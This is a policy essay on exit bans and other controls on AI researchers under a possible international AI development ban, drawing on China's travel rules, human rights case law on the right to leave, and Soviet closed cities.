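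China's internet regulator also tried to reassure the public, writing that the measures target illegal cross-border activity and not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Trivium, a consultancy quoted in the story, saw the rules as a sign of how serious China is about keeping key technical knowledge at home.

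Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, is more worried about how officials will use their discretion. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), he argues that officials can define security and criminal activity vaguely and easily change the definitions. Outsiders will learn what the rules mean only when officials apply them. This criticism is fair, especially of the third ground, because a researcher may not know which conversations count as technology exports.

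The official reassurance also does not address the main complaint about the AI controls, which is that an engineer who needs approval for a vacation may have broken no law. Human rights law governs whether a state may restrict such a person. It protects the right to leave one's country but allows some limits.

### What a development ban could reuse

A government enforcing a ban could copy parts of this system, in which one body decides, the immigration service enforces the decision, and the person normally receives written reasons. It could also copy the link between violations and travel, so that someone who had illegally shared a banned method might lose the right to visit states outside the ban. China's wide definition of technology transfer would be useful too, because it treats training a foreign team much like shipping it a product.

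Travel controls under a ban would have to target different destinations. China's informal controls began with advice to avoid the United States, but under a treaty led by both countries, a Chinese researcher who moved to Boston would still be subject to the ban. Blocking that move would protect China's advantage without strengthening the ban. It could also weaken enforcement, since the draft treaty relies on Chinese and American auditors working in each other's countries. A better rule would allow unrestricted travel between member states and require approval only for long stays or jobs in states outside the ban.

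A government could also cheat by refusing to let its best engineers leave, claiming to be enforcing the ban while employing them on a secret project. To guard against this, members could agree to report every refusal to the treaty body and let its inspectors interview the people affected. A cluster of refusals at one institute would give inspectors a reason to visit it.

Governments might use milder measures instead of exit controls. Alexander Yen, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, opposes copying China's coercion but suggests that governments could attach conditions when public money trains strategically important experts. These might include a waiting period before taking certain jobs, repayment of training costs, or a duty to report later employment. Experts could still leave, and a rich foreign employer could easily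 repay the training costs for them.

### How knowledge leaves anyway

Travel controls would not stop an engineer from advising a foreign team by video call. An hour a week would add up to about 50 hours of help a year. Song and Guan warn companies that conversations, remote access and cloud storage may all count as technology transfers, so the law can cover such help. Detecting it would require monitoring communications, which is far more intrusive than checking passports. Calls are a poor substitute for working side by side when the skill is tacit, so travel controls would still delay a rival that needed a whole team.

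Changing citizenship can partly free a researcher from these controls. China does not recognize dual nationality, and a citizen who settles abroad and becomes a foreign national automatically loses Chinese citizenship, so Article 4 would no longer apply. But CISTEC notes that China can also stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects in a criminal case or another law provides for it. A former citizen who went back to visit family might still be unable to leave.

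Exit controls could deter experts abroad from returning. Suppose a country has 1,000 experts at home, and controls cut the share who leave each year from 1% to 0.2%, so eight fewer leave. If 100 experts abroad would normally return each year, the country loses overall once the controls lead more than eight of them to stay away. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a government could stop most departures and still end up with fewer experts than it would have had without controls.

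The effect on a development ban would depend on where the absent experts lived. Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States would remain under the ban if both countries enforced it. If they stayed in a country outside the ban, that country's laboratories might gain more from these researchers than they lost because of the exit controls.

Experts at home may also avoid any employer or field that would make them lose their passports. This is a drawback for China, which wants talented people to build advanced AI. Nusca quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, who told a Singapore newspaper that incentives matter more than penalties for keeping talent. Under a ban, discouraging people from frontier research would be one aim, but travel restrictions could also give them a reason to hide expertise that an authority wanted them to declare.

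### Conferences, hiring and returns so far

The public evidence on the effects of China's controls is mostly anecdotal. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris, and that another founder had canceled a visit to the United States after guidance from Beijing. The canceled visit looks like a direct effect of the controls, but Liang rarely appears in public and might have stayed home anyway.

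Conference attendance would be easier to count but hard to interpret, because Chinese researchers also have trouble getting visas. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, added a second site in Mexico City in 2025 partly because of visa problems. A useful study would compare researchers at the affected companies with similar Chinese researchers at universities, before and after May 2026. If attendance fell in both groups, visas would be a more likely explanation than the new approvals.

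The controls have not deterred every expert from returning. In December 2025, months after the reports about DeepSeek's passports, Tencent named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. Yen is therefore mistaken in writing that there have been no publicly reported high-profile moves from Western AI companies to Chinese ones. The appointment came before the May 2026 extension, so it is little evidence of how experts abroad will respond to wider controls or to restrictions on their families.

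The controls also cannot explain the long decline in AI talent moving to the United States. The Next Web cites an 89% fall since 2017, but most of that period came before the first warnings. Hiring may provide better evidence. If the affected companies had to raise pay sharply to attract people from abroad while similar companies outside the controls did not, the lost freedom to travel would be one likely cause.

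## Checking exit bans against the right to leave one's country

Travel controls can stop an engineer who has broken no law from visiting family abroad. Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. The declaration is not a treaty, but Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) makes the right binding on states that ratify the covenant.

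A state may limit the right if the restriction meets four conditions:

- It has a basis in law, so people can find out when it applies.
- It serves a legitimate aim, such as national security, public order, public health or the rights of others.
- It is necessary, meaning that it works and that no milder measure would do.
- It is proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the burden on the person.

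An exit ban meant to prevent a catastrophe has a legitimate aim, and a legislature can give it a basis in law. Disputes over exit bans on AI experts would therefore mostly be about whether the bans are necessary and proportionate.

### What the right covers and which states it binds

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) explains Article 12 of the Covenant. The right to leave covers vacations as well as emigration, and it includes choosing a destination and getting a passport. States must also prevent private interference, so a government could not let employers hold their engineers' passports. The committee is concerned about other common obstacles, including demands for an employer's supporting statement, limits on relatives traveling together, and deposits that travelers lose if they do not return.

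The committee also says that a state would fail the tests of necessity and proportionality if it stopped someone from leaving "merely" because that person knows state secrets. Given the word "merely", a ban could still pass if it were based on further evidence, such as a plan to sell the secret. The committee's comments are not binding, but courts have relied on this comment.

The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that people could not enforce it directly in American courts. China signed in 1998 but has never ratified, so Article 12 does not bind it. The committee expects states to give reasons for an exit ban, but China's September 2026 exit rules let officials withhold them. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and Israel are all parties, while Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not signed. The United States and China,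 which would lead the draft treaty, are therefore among the countries where a researcher would find it hardest to use the Covenant.

Europeans have a stronger remedy because Protocol 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the same right, and individuals can take a state to court over it. France and Germany have ratified the protocol, but Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has not.

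### Three rulings on Russian secret-holders

Russian law let the authorities stop people who had seen top-secret information from going abroad for up to five years after they last had access to it. A government commission could extend this to ten.

Arkadiy Bartik worked from 1977 to 1996 for a state bureau that designed rockets. In 1997 his father fell ill in Germany, but officials refused Bartik a passport until 2001, by which time he had been unable to travel abroad for 24 years. In *Case of Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the refusal was lawful under Russian rules and had a legitimate aim, but could find no link between the ban and the protection of secrets. The Soviet Union had combined its travel ban with censorship of mail and a ban on unsupervised contact with foreigners. Once those other controls ended, someone in Bartik's position could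 pass on a secret without travelling abroad.

Sergey Soltysyak was an army officer at the Baikonur launch site who had access to secret data on rocket tests. In *Case of Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the government argued that his case differed from the previous one because he had signed a contract accepting a travel restriction and had received a 20% pay rise for his access to secrets. It also argued that foreign spies or terrorists might abduct him abroad. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed the abduction risk as conjecture because nobody had assessed the danger to Soltysyak himself. The authorities had also kept the ban in place for about eight months after its legal basis expired. By then Russia was the only member of the Council of Europe that still stopped former secret-holders from making private trips abroad, so the judges required an especially strong justification and did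 not find one.

*Case of Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018) concerned ten people whom Russia had barred from going abroad for roughly three to five years after they left their jobs. Gennadiy Berkovich, who worked for a bureau that developed air defense weapons, had gone to France, China and Greece on business while he still had access to secrets. Igor Boldyrev, an army officer, had visited his parents in Estonia more than ten times during his service. After he left the army, officials would not let him visit his sick mother or attend her funeral. A Moscow court called his parents' poor health legally irrelevant. The European judges found it odd that Russia had restricted these people least when their knowledge of secrets was most recent.

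The government argued that all ten applicants had agreed to the restriction by taking the job. The judges rejected this because the applicants could not negotiate their standard contracts and were paid extra for handling secrets, not for staying in the country afterward. An AI authority that made an exit ban a condition of every research license would face the same objection.

These judgments did little for the applicants, because every ban had already expired. Russia had still not changed its law by 2018, and two years later the court was considering a similar complaint in *Baranov v. Russia* (2020). Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022. The court still rules on earlier events, with 156 judgments against or concerning Russia in 2025 (European Court of Human Rights, 2026), but it cannot make Russia comply. A researcher who has a job offer abroad or a dying parent to visit therefore needs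 a domestic judge who can act within days.

### Sending a secret without leaving home

The European judges' reasoning applies well to AI secrets that fit in a message. Someone who knew an unpublished rule like Chinchilla scaling could send it abroad in a minute, so holding that person's passport would protect almost nothing. The exit ban would be more effective if the government also monitored calls and messages, but that would recreate the Soviet system that gave Bartik's ban its original purpose.

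The reasoning is weaker for tacit knowledge, which is hard to pass on by message or video. A government could therefore show a link between an exit ban and its purpose that Russia could not.

That argument supports restricting a two-year job in a state outside the ban, but not a week with a sick parent. The three Russian cases concerned private trips, and the judges did not decide whether a state may restrict emigration by people with secrets. They noted that Armenia and Ukraine restricted such emigration but allowed private travel. A family visit may turn into a permanent move, but a government relying on that risk would need some reason to think the particular engineer was unlikely to return.

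### American passport cases

Federal law generally forbids American citizens from leaving the country without a valid passport, so refusing or revoking one works much like an exit ban. The Supreme Court has protected foreign travel less than the European judges have, but it has twice ruled against broad restrictions.

The State Department denied passports to the artist Rockwell Kent and the psychiatrist Walter Briehl because of their alleged Communist beliefs and associations. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the right to travel is part of the liberty the Constitution protects and that Congress had not authorized the department to refuse passports on these grounds. The Court did not decide whether Congress could authorize such refusals.

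Congress had separately made it a crime for members of registered Communist organizations to apply for or use a passport. The U.S. Supreme Court struck this law down in 1964, in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State*. The Court found that the law presumed every member was dangerous, with no chance to prove otherwise, and applied regardless of the member's role in the organization, destination or reason for travel. It also found that Congress could have used less drastic means. The Court rejected the argument that the law was acceptable because members could regain the right to travel by giving up their membership. AI experts would not have even that option, because they cannot give up what they know.

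In 1979, the U.S. government revoked the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, because he was traveling around the world to expose the agency's officers and sources. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the revocation in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), holding that the freedom to travel abroad is subordinate to national security. The Court noted that the regulation allowed revocation only where "serious damage" was likely. The government was responding to what Agee had done rather than to his beliefs.

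Lower courts have since become more deferential. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld a law that lets the government take passports from people with large unpaid tax debts.

### Mordechai Vanunu's yearly orders

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's secret nuclear center near Dimona from 1976 to 1985. In 1986 he gave photographs and technical details to *The Sunday Times* in London. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Two days before his release in April 2004, the interior minister barred him from leaving Israel for twelve months. The military also forbade him to contact foreigners or go near airports and borders without permission.

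Vanunu challenged both orders. In *HCJ 5211/04* (2004), the Supreme Court of Israel examined evidence about him personally, which the Russian courts had failed to do in their cases. Guards had found notebooks in his cell in which he had redrawn parts of the nuclear center from memory and translated his notes into English. In letters from prison he had promised to publish everything he knew. A nuclear expert who had questioned him for the newspaper believed he had no secrets left, but government experts disagreed. With his lawyers' consent, the judges heard those experts without Vanunu or the lawyers present. They upheld the exit ban partly because it lasted only a year, after which the minister would have to reconsider it.

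Human Rights Watch (2004) objected that the restrictions on Vanunu violated due process, and Amnesty International UK later called them arbitrary and unnecessary. The government kept renewing them. The Jerusalem Post reports that the judges in one later case upheld the restrictions but agreed that officials should review them regularly and rigorously. The judges ruled against him again in December 2019, according to The Jewish Press (2019). The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel* adds that the judges still believed he had undisclosed secrets and wanted to reveal them, though they urged the state to ease his conditions.

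Vanunu announced another one-year renewal of his exit ban in July 2024. Hall (2026) writes in *40 years later*, an article for an anti-nuclear doctors' group, that Vanunu still may not leave Israel, but cites no official order from 2025 or 2026. Vanunu's knowledge of Dimona is now more than 40 years old. If Hall is right, orders of a year or less each have kept him in Israel for 22 years, longer than his prison sentence.

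### Three designs for AI experts

A government that wants to keep AI experts from helping a state outside the ban could forbid all covered persons to leave the country, impose a fixed cooling-off period after secret work, or ask a judge for an order against a particular person.

A **blanket ban** would almost certainly fail in the European Court of Human Rights. It would be broader than the Russian law, which had a time limit and applied only to people who had seen top-secret information. It would also conflict with General Comment 27 because it would confine people solely for what they know. American judges are harder to predict. A ban without clear authority from Congress would probably fail under *Kent*, and one that ignored people's destinations and reasons for travel would resemble the law in *Aptheker*. However, that law also burdened freedom of association, and judges might defer more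 to a rule based on dangerous knowledge.

Russia's five-year rule was a **cooling-off period**, and it failed three times. A better version might last one year and cover only jobs and long stays in states outside the ban, with quick exceptions for family emergencies. The government would have to explain the length. Competitors currently catch up within months, which supports a short period, though a successful ban would weaken that argument. A short period is also easier to defend as proportionate. An Israeli ruling quoted in a petition by the rights group HaMoked treats a restriction lasting years as much more serious than one lasting days. This narrower design has a reasonable chance of being upheld in Europe, where judges have not settled the question of work abroad, and probably a better chance in the United States.

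An **individual order** is the most likely to survive in court. The government might show that an engineer had copied unpublished training code and accepted a job with a secret project abroad. Such evidence would resemble the case against Agee and meet the European judges' requirement that the particular person be assessed. The judge should also ask whether a milder measure would work, such as taking back the code or allowing a short trip.

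Judicial review alone does not make these orders safe. Russia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2012 that officials must consider the nature of the secret and the purpose of the trip, but other Russian judges kept checking little more than the paperwork. Governments can also use individual orders against critics. On November 13, 2026, Israel barred Shawan Jabarin, head of the Palestinian rights group Al-Haq, from traveling abroad, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel Bans Travel for Prominent Palestinian Rights Defender* (2026). An AI law could reduce these risks by requiring new evidence for each renewal, setting a maximum total length, and letting a security-cleared advocate challenge secret evidence.

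Individual orders would also stop fewer people. In the earlier example, five of 500 experts leave each year, and a rival needs 20 of them. If the authorities had enough evidence to stop two of the five each year, the rival would expect to wait nearly seven years instead of four. A blanket ban that cut departures to one a year would extend the wait to about 20 years. Individual orders are legally safer, but they could therefore give up much of the delay that makes exit controls attractive.

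### When human survival is at stake

Supporters of a blanket ban could argue that these cases involved much smaller dangers. If one expert's departure would raise the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, the expected loss would be 800 of the roughly eight billion people alive. Even if the expert had only a 1% chance of leaving, preventing the departure would save eight lives in expectation. A few years without foreign travel would be a small harm by comparison.

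Supporters of an exit ban could add that a government shouldn't need evidence about each person when the danger comes from a group. Any one of the 500 experts is unlikely to leave in a given year, but at least one almost certainly will. Governments sometimes restrict whole groups for this reason. In March 2020 Australia barred its citizens from leaving without an exemption, partly to stop them from bringing the coronavirus home, and a federal court upheld the ban the following year.

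The size of the danger could justify acting on weaker evidence than a court would accept for an ordinary trade secret, and placing a heavier burden on the person. But it bears mainly on proportionality, and the government would still have to show that the measure was necessary. Stopping a traveler who carries a virus directly limits its spread, but an exit ban doesn't prevent an expert from sending a training method by message, however dangerous the method is. The calculation above assumes that keeping the expert at home removes the whole risk, which the government would have to prove.

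The argument also has no obvious limit. With stakes this high, a one-in-a-million chance that a student would someday help a rival could justify confining the student for life. General Comment 27 forbids restrictions that turn the exception into the rule. A government could comply by showing why a particular person's departure would matter and why milder measures would fail. It might be able to show this about the tacit knowledge of a small team that a rival was actively recruiting. It would have much more trouble showing it for 20,000 covered researchers, most of whom want to go abroad for a vacation or a conference.

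### Suspending the right in an emergency

Article 4 of the Covenant lets a state suspend some rights, including the right to leave, during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. A state that does this, which is called derogation, must notify the other parties, avoid certain kinds of discrimination, and take only measures that the situation strictly requires. The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar provision.

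A credible threat of extinction could meet the definition of an emergency, but a government that derogated from the right to leave would still have to justify an exit ban. The Human Rights Committee's General Comment 29 (2001) says that emergency measures must be temporary, and that the restrictions on movement allowed outside emergencies are generally sufficient in crises such as natural disasters and major industrial accidents. The government would have to explain why those restrictions were not enough for AI experts.

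Derogations must be temporary, but a development ban may last decades. Israel has been under a declared state of emergency since 1948, and the minister's order against Vanunu relied on a regulation from that year. A state could more easily defend a derogation lasting a few weeks after an event such as the theft of a research-capable model, while investigators identified the thieves and sought court orders against them.

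## Soviet closed cities and the making of a watched technical class

The Soviet Union restricted its nuclear weapons experts as a group, rather than through individual orders like those Israel uses against Mordechai Vanunu. It built towns around their laboratories and factories and controlled who could enter or leave. Stalin's government began building these towns after 1945 to catch up with the United States in nuclear weapons, and Russia still keeps ten nuclear towns closed.

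### Life behind the fence

Prisoners from the Gulag, the Soviet labor camp system, largely built the closed cities. Siddiqi argues in *Atomized urbanism* (2021) that planners also borrowed the camps' physical isolation and coded language. Public maps left the cities out, and officials gave each one a name that combined a larger city's name with a postal number. Sarov, where scientists designed the first Soviet nuclear bombs, was called Arzamas-16 for many years.

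At first, officials took specialists' passports and let them leave the closed cities only in emergencies, such as the death of a close relative, according to *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* from the state-backed outlet Gateway to Russia. Travelers had to prove the emergency, give their route, sign a secrecy pledge and use a cover story. The rules eased in 1954, and in 1957 residents received long-term passes that initially let them leave once a week. Anyone who returned late could lose the pass for three months.

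The secrecy extended to children. Nadezhda Kutepova grew up in Ozersk, the town beside the Mayak plutonium plant, and visited her grandmother every summer in the 1970s and 1980s. Her parents told her never to say where she was from and to get away from anyone who asked. Her birth certificate lists her birthplace as Chelyabinsk, a large city nearby.

NTI's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* puts the population of these towns at 600,000 residents and workers. Few of them could have designed a weapon. In Lesnoy, the warhead plant employs 9,000 people, nearly a fifth of the population. If the proportion was similar in the other towns, about 480,000 people lived under the closed-city rules because of where a relative or neighbor worked.

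### Security offices inside institutes

Many Soviet scientists with secret knowledge lived in ordinary cities, where their employers watched them. *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) describes the "First Department", a security office that every enterprise had to have under rules issued in 1948. The office answered to the enterprise's director but had direct contact with the state security ministry, later the KGB. Its staff collected secrecy oaths and questionnaires about employees' backgrounds, locked up secret papers and inspected laboratories.

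These offices put much of their effort into guarding documents. In 1954 a rocket engineer lost two copies of a report that was stamped secret. A commission found nothing secret in it, but because of the stamp, the search continued for months and spread to at least three other institutes.

Contact with foreigners created more paperwork. In 1969, engineers back from a machine tool exhibition in Paris wrote a 350-page report, unaware that a new order had made all reports on foreign trips secret. The First Department told them to copy the whole report by hand so that typists cleared for secret work could retype it. It relented only under pressure from the head of the enterprise.

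When desktop computers arrived in the 1980s, First Departments sealed copiers and printers over national holidays but ignored the computers, because no paper came out of them. An AI authority could leave a similar gap if it logged every file transfer but missed a training method that an engineer explained over lunch.

### Refusing to let people emigrate

Soviet citizens needed permission to emigrate, and from about 1970 large numbers of Jews applied to leave, mostly for Israel. Officials often refused, saying that the applicant, or sometimes a relative, had known state secrets. Those refused became known as refuseniks.

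Alexander Lerner, a leading specialist in cybernetics, the study of control systems, applied to emigrate in 1971. He lost his post and could not leave until 1988. The electrochemist Benjamin Levich waited from 1972 to 1978 for permission to leave. Scientists who had lost their jobs held seminars in Moscow apartments to keep up with their fields. The police arrested one of the organizers, the computer scientist Viktor Brailovsky, in 1980, and a court sentenced him to internal exile.

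Refuseniks usually could not find out which secret was the reason for their refusal or when it would expire. Emigration figures also suggest that secrecy was often a pretext. About 51,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1979, when it wanted better relations with the United States, but fewer than 1,000 left in 1986. The number of people who knew secrets cannot have changed that much in seven years.

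### Good pay and full shops

Good pay and living conditions, as well as force, kept people in the closed cities. The historian Kate Brown says in *Plutopia*, a 2017 Carnegie Council interview, that workers in the plutonium towns earned 30% more than other working-class people nearby. Gateway to Russia puts the premium at 15% to 20%. Workers also had good housing, teachers with doctorates, and shops as well stocked as those of the Moscow leadership. According to the Wilson Center's *Plutopia*, an account of a talk by Brown, Stalin assured Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's chief physicist, that even a poor country could give a few people country houses and cars.

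Managers saw comfort as a security measure. The single laborers who built the plants drank, fought and quit, so managers wanted operators with families and something to lose. In History News Network's *Kate Brown*, Brown says that officials chose residents partly for loyalty and that those who questioned their superiors knew they could lose their place. At Mayak, officials treated the local Muslim minorities as security threats and did not hire them. Soldiers and prisoners did the most dangerous work.

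In Brown's words, residents "gave up their civil and biological rights for consumer rights". By biological rights she means the right to live free of contamination. Residents could hardly have made an informed choice, because Soviet leaders hid the health effects of radiation for years. The bargain also relied on poverty outside the closed cities. A slightly higher salary and a well-stocked shop would be much less likely to satisfy an AI researcher with a lucrative job offer abroad.

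### What residents thought of the fence

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Ozersk residents voted to keep their fence and guards. The Guardian's *The graveyard of the Earth* (2016) reported that most residents still did not want to leave, though they knew about the contamination, and that they saw themselves as Russia's "chosen ones".

In openDemocracy's *Behind the wire*, residents of Lesnoy said they were used to the passes and valued the quiet. Some thought opening the town would help its economy. Dmitry Nikishkin, a former Paralympic skier, had competed in Japan and the United States but lost the chance to go abroad when he took a job at the plant. He said he would like to travel more freely. A 16-year-old planned to move to Moscow because there was nothing to do in Lesnoy.

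These opinions come from people who passed the security checks and stayed. Residents who go to prison cannot return, even if their families still live in the town. By the 1990s, the fence mainly kept outsiders out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Closed Cities* (2011) quotes a magazine's account of visitors sneaking in through holes in it, at the risk of a fine and expulsion. A vote to keep strangers out does not show that residents would have accepted the travel rules of the 1940s.

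Kutepova, who became a human rights campaigner, gives less flattering reasons why the fence has survived. She says that the state pays for the towns' security, which saves the nuclear industry money, and that the security service has power over every business because it decides who may enter. She went into exile after Russian state television accused her in 2015 of spying.

### Bombs, delays and Andrei Sakharov

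Under this system, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the closed towns built warheads throughout the Cold War. No leading Soviet bomb designer is known to have defected in that time. The towns' fences only partly explain this, since almost no Soviet citizen could freely leave the country.

Soviet planners had partly copied Los Alamos, the fenced American town where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. Its residents needed passes, and censors read their mail. The physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. Confinement therefore held Soviet experts more successfully than it protected American secrets.

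Harrison argues in *Secret Leviathan* that secrecy also made Soviet officials slower, more hesitant and less well informed, and that the leadership accepted this as necessary for survival. Stanford University Press' *Chapter 1 Excerpt for Secret Leviathan* gives an example from 1948, when the interior ministry refused to confirm the number of prisoners and guards to the finance ministry, which needed the figures to budget for the camps.

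Secrecy also harmed science. Around 1950, Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm worked out the idea behind the tokamak, a magnetic device for nuclear fusion, but foreign scientists did not learn of it until late in the 1950s. Many Western physicists doubted later Soviet results until a British team went to Moscow in 1969 and confirmed them with its own equipment. Laboratories around the world then adopted the design.

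Sakharov's career shows that privilege and isolation did not guarantee obedience. He worked at Arzamas-16 from 1950 to 1968, helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and received the country's highest honors. After the foreign press published his 1968 essay calling for disarmament and intellectual freedom, officials barred him from secret work.

In 1975 Andrei Sakharov won the Nobel Peace Prize, but the government cited his knowledge of secrets and would not let him collect it. His wife, Elena Bonner, accepted it for him. In January 1980, after he criticized the invasion of Afghanistan, the authorities sent him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, and kept him there for nearly seven years. The state also used his family against him by refusing to let the fiancée of Bonner's son join him in the United States, and in 1981 Sakharov and Bonner went on hunger strike to get her permission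 to leave. Sakharov first traveled to the West in November 1988, twenty years after he lost access to secrets.

### Treason charges over conference talks

Russia no longer requires exit visas, but Ermolaeva (2024) argues in *Soviet Legacies in Russian (B)order-Making and (B)order-Crossing* that the state increasingly draws on the Soviet aim of "holding its people in". The state can also control scientists through treason law, by prosecuting them years after a trip it allowed.

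Since 2022, Russia has arrested three scientists from one Novosibirsk institute who study hypersonics, or flight at more than five times the speed of sound. President Vladimir Putin has praised Russia's hypersonic missiles as the best in the world. Courts sentenced Anatoly Maslov to 14 years in May 2024 and Alexander Shiplyuk, the institute's director, to 15 years that September. Shiplyuk's case reportedly concerned a 2017 conference in China, and he maintained that the information was freely available online. The case against the third, Valery Zvegintsev, reportedly began with an article in an Iranian journal.

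Their colleagues wrote in an open letter in May 2023 that an expert commission at the institute had repeatedly checked the men's papers and talks and found nothing restricted. The colleagues said they no longer knew how to do their jobs, since work that had earned praise could later lead to prison. The trials were secret, so outsiders cannot rule out that prosecutors had evidence of a real leak. If the colleagues are right, official approval gave the scientists no protection. An AI law that required researchers to submit papers for review would need to bar imprisonment for publishing work the reviewers had cleared, unless the author deceived them.

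### FBI files on American scientists

Democracies have watched their scientists too. After the Soviet bomb test in 1949, American congressmen debated whether they could ever trust the country's top physicists, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books. The Oppenheimer case is the best known, but the FBI investigated many others. Its file on Albert Einstein exceeded 1,400 pages, although he never worked on the bomb project. In 1949 Congress also required FBI investigations of young scientists who held Atomic Energy Commission fellowships for unclassified research.

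In 1948 a congressional committee called Edward Condon, the physicist who ran the National Bureau of Standards, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Investigators cleared him several times, but he left a job in industry in 1954 after the government suspended his clearance again. Unlike a Soviet physicist under similar suspicion, he could still expect open support from his colleagues, and he served as president of the largest American scientific society in 1953.

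The FBI mostly watched scientists because of their politics. The case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket expert in California, is closer to the Soviet ones because officials restricted his movement for what he knew. They revoked his clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties, then stopped him from leaving for China and kept him near Los Angeles for five years. The government let him leave in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile program. The confinement delayed his help to China, but the suspicion probably made him more willing to give it.

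### Four features to check

Four features make it possible to check whether a system of controls is creating a watched technical class, whose members the state keeps observing because of what they know:

- **Status depends on knowledge, not conduct.** People cannot leave the group by behaving well.
- **The controls have no clear end date.** The rules set no limit, or officials can keep extending it.
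- **Relatives face restrictions** because of the expert's work.
- **Experts depend on the state for work.** They need its approval to use their skills, and losing that approval could end their careers.

The table compares four systems. The draft treaty is the one by Scher and colleagues, together with the monitoring methods in Scher's later paper.

| Feature | Soviet secret-holders | China's reported AI controls | Draft treaty and Scher's methods | US pathogen program |
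|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status depends on knowledge | Yes | Largely | Partly, since past work counts | No, current access counts |
| No clear end date | Yes | Apparently | Yes | No, approval lasts three years |
| Relatives face restrictions | Yes | Yes, for some | No | No |
| Dependence on the state for work | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

China's controls come closest to the Soviet pattern, especially since they reportedly began to cover some experts' families. But many of China's AI experts work for private companies and can change employers. The draft treaty is much milder. Scher mentions relatives only as people who might receive asylum along with a whistleblower. Researchers could take any job outside restricted research, though they would need official approval to work in areas close to their old specialty.

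The treaty's weakest point is the missing end date, since Scher and colleagues expect a halt could last decades. Suppose the controls cover 20,000 current researchers, and 1,000 of them leave the field and are replaced each year. After 20 years, a rule with no end date would also cover 20,000 former researchers, ignoring deaths. A rule that expired five years after a researcher left would cover only 5,000 of them.

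### Who could contradict the government?

A government that controlled everyone able to build or inspect advanced AI would also control nearly everyone able to disprove its claims. It could say that a secret project was harmless or that a rival had broken the ban, and the people qualified to disagree would need its permission to work or travel.

The Soviet Union was able to keep accidents in its nuclear industry secret. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak and contaminated a large area. The government hid the accident from the public and did not acknowledge it until 1989. When the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in a British magazine in 1976, the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish, and the people who could have confirmed it worked inside a closed city.

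Brown searched for whistleblowers at Mayak and at Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington State. Over the plants' four decades of operation, she found one at Mayak, a KGB agent, and none at Hanford before the 1980s. Hanford's workers lived in a democracy, but they too had good jobs and subsidized homes to lose. Other workers at either plant may have complained in ways that left no record, but the scarcity is still a serious problem for Scher's plan, which relies heavily on whistleblowers to reveal secret projects. Heavy controls on researchers could therefore weaken one of the best ways of enforcing a ban.

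Interviews by foreign inspectors could suffer in the same way if the researcher's home state sits in, as the draft treaty allows. In January 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, reported that none of the 11 people his team had asked for private interviews in Iraq had agreed to speak without an Iraqi official present. Iraq no longer had the weapons inspectors were looking for, so honest private interviews might have helped its case, but inspectors had little reason to believe people the government could punish.

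A government could also use the controls against ordinary critics by delaying a travel permit, reopening a background check or classifying a critic's research, and each decision would look like routine security. The officials who grant permission to work should therefore not also decide whether a complaint about the government is true.

### Time limits, independent review and published figures

Time limits work only if officials respect them and cannot keep renewing them, which was the problem with the Russian and Israeli travel bans. A maximum total length would be useful for exit bans and every other control on a researcher, including registration and interviews.

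Independent review should begin before a restriction takes effect. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants, which would protect researchers from foreign inspectors as well as from their own government. In the United States, a Senate committee exposed many of the FBI's abuses only in 1975 and 1976, more than twenty years after Condon and Oppenheimer lost their clearances. The attorney general then limited the FBI's domestic security investigations.

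Published statistics would let outsiders see whether the class was growing. The authority could report how many people are under controls and for how long, how many it has released, and how many appeals have succeeded. Most of these figures would reveal nothing about the research. The Soviet government could not have published similar figures for its closed cities without admitting that the cities existed.

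Britain has come close to keeping all three safeguards in its system for restricting terrorism suspects whom it cannot prosecute or deport. Under a 2011 law, a minister can limit a suspect's travel, contacts and use of computers, but normally needs a judge's permission first. The minister must report to Parliament every three months on how many people are under restrictions, and an independent reviewer examines the system. The law replaced orders that ministers could renew indefinitely with measures capped at two years unless there was evidence of new terrorism-related activity. Parliament raised the cap to five years in 2021.

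The American pathogen program also has time-limited approvals, an appeals process and yearly figures. But Britain's system depends on suspected conduct and the American one on current access, so neither watches people solely because of what they know, and people have a way out of both. The Soviet Union kept none of these three safeguards for its secret-holders, and Russia and Israel kept their time limits only in form. An AI authority would be more likely to keep all three safeguards if it followed the British and American examples, ending routine controls a fixed time after a researcher's access ends and requiring evidence of misconduct for anything longer.

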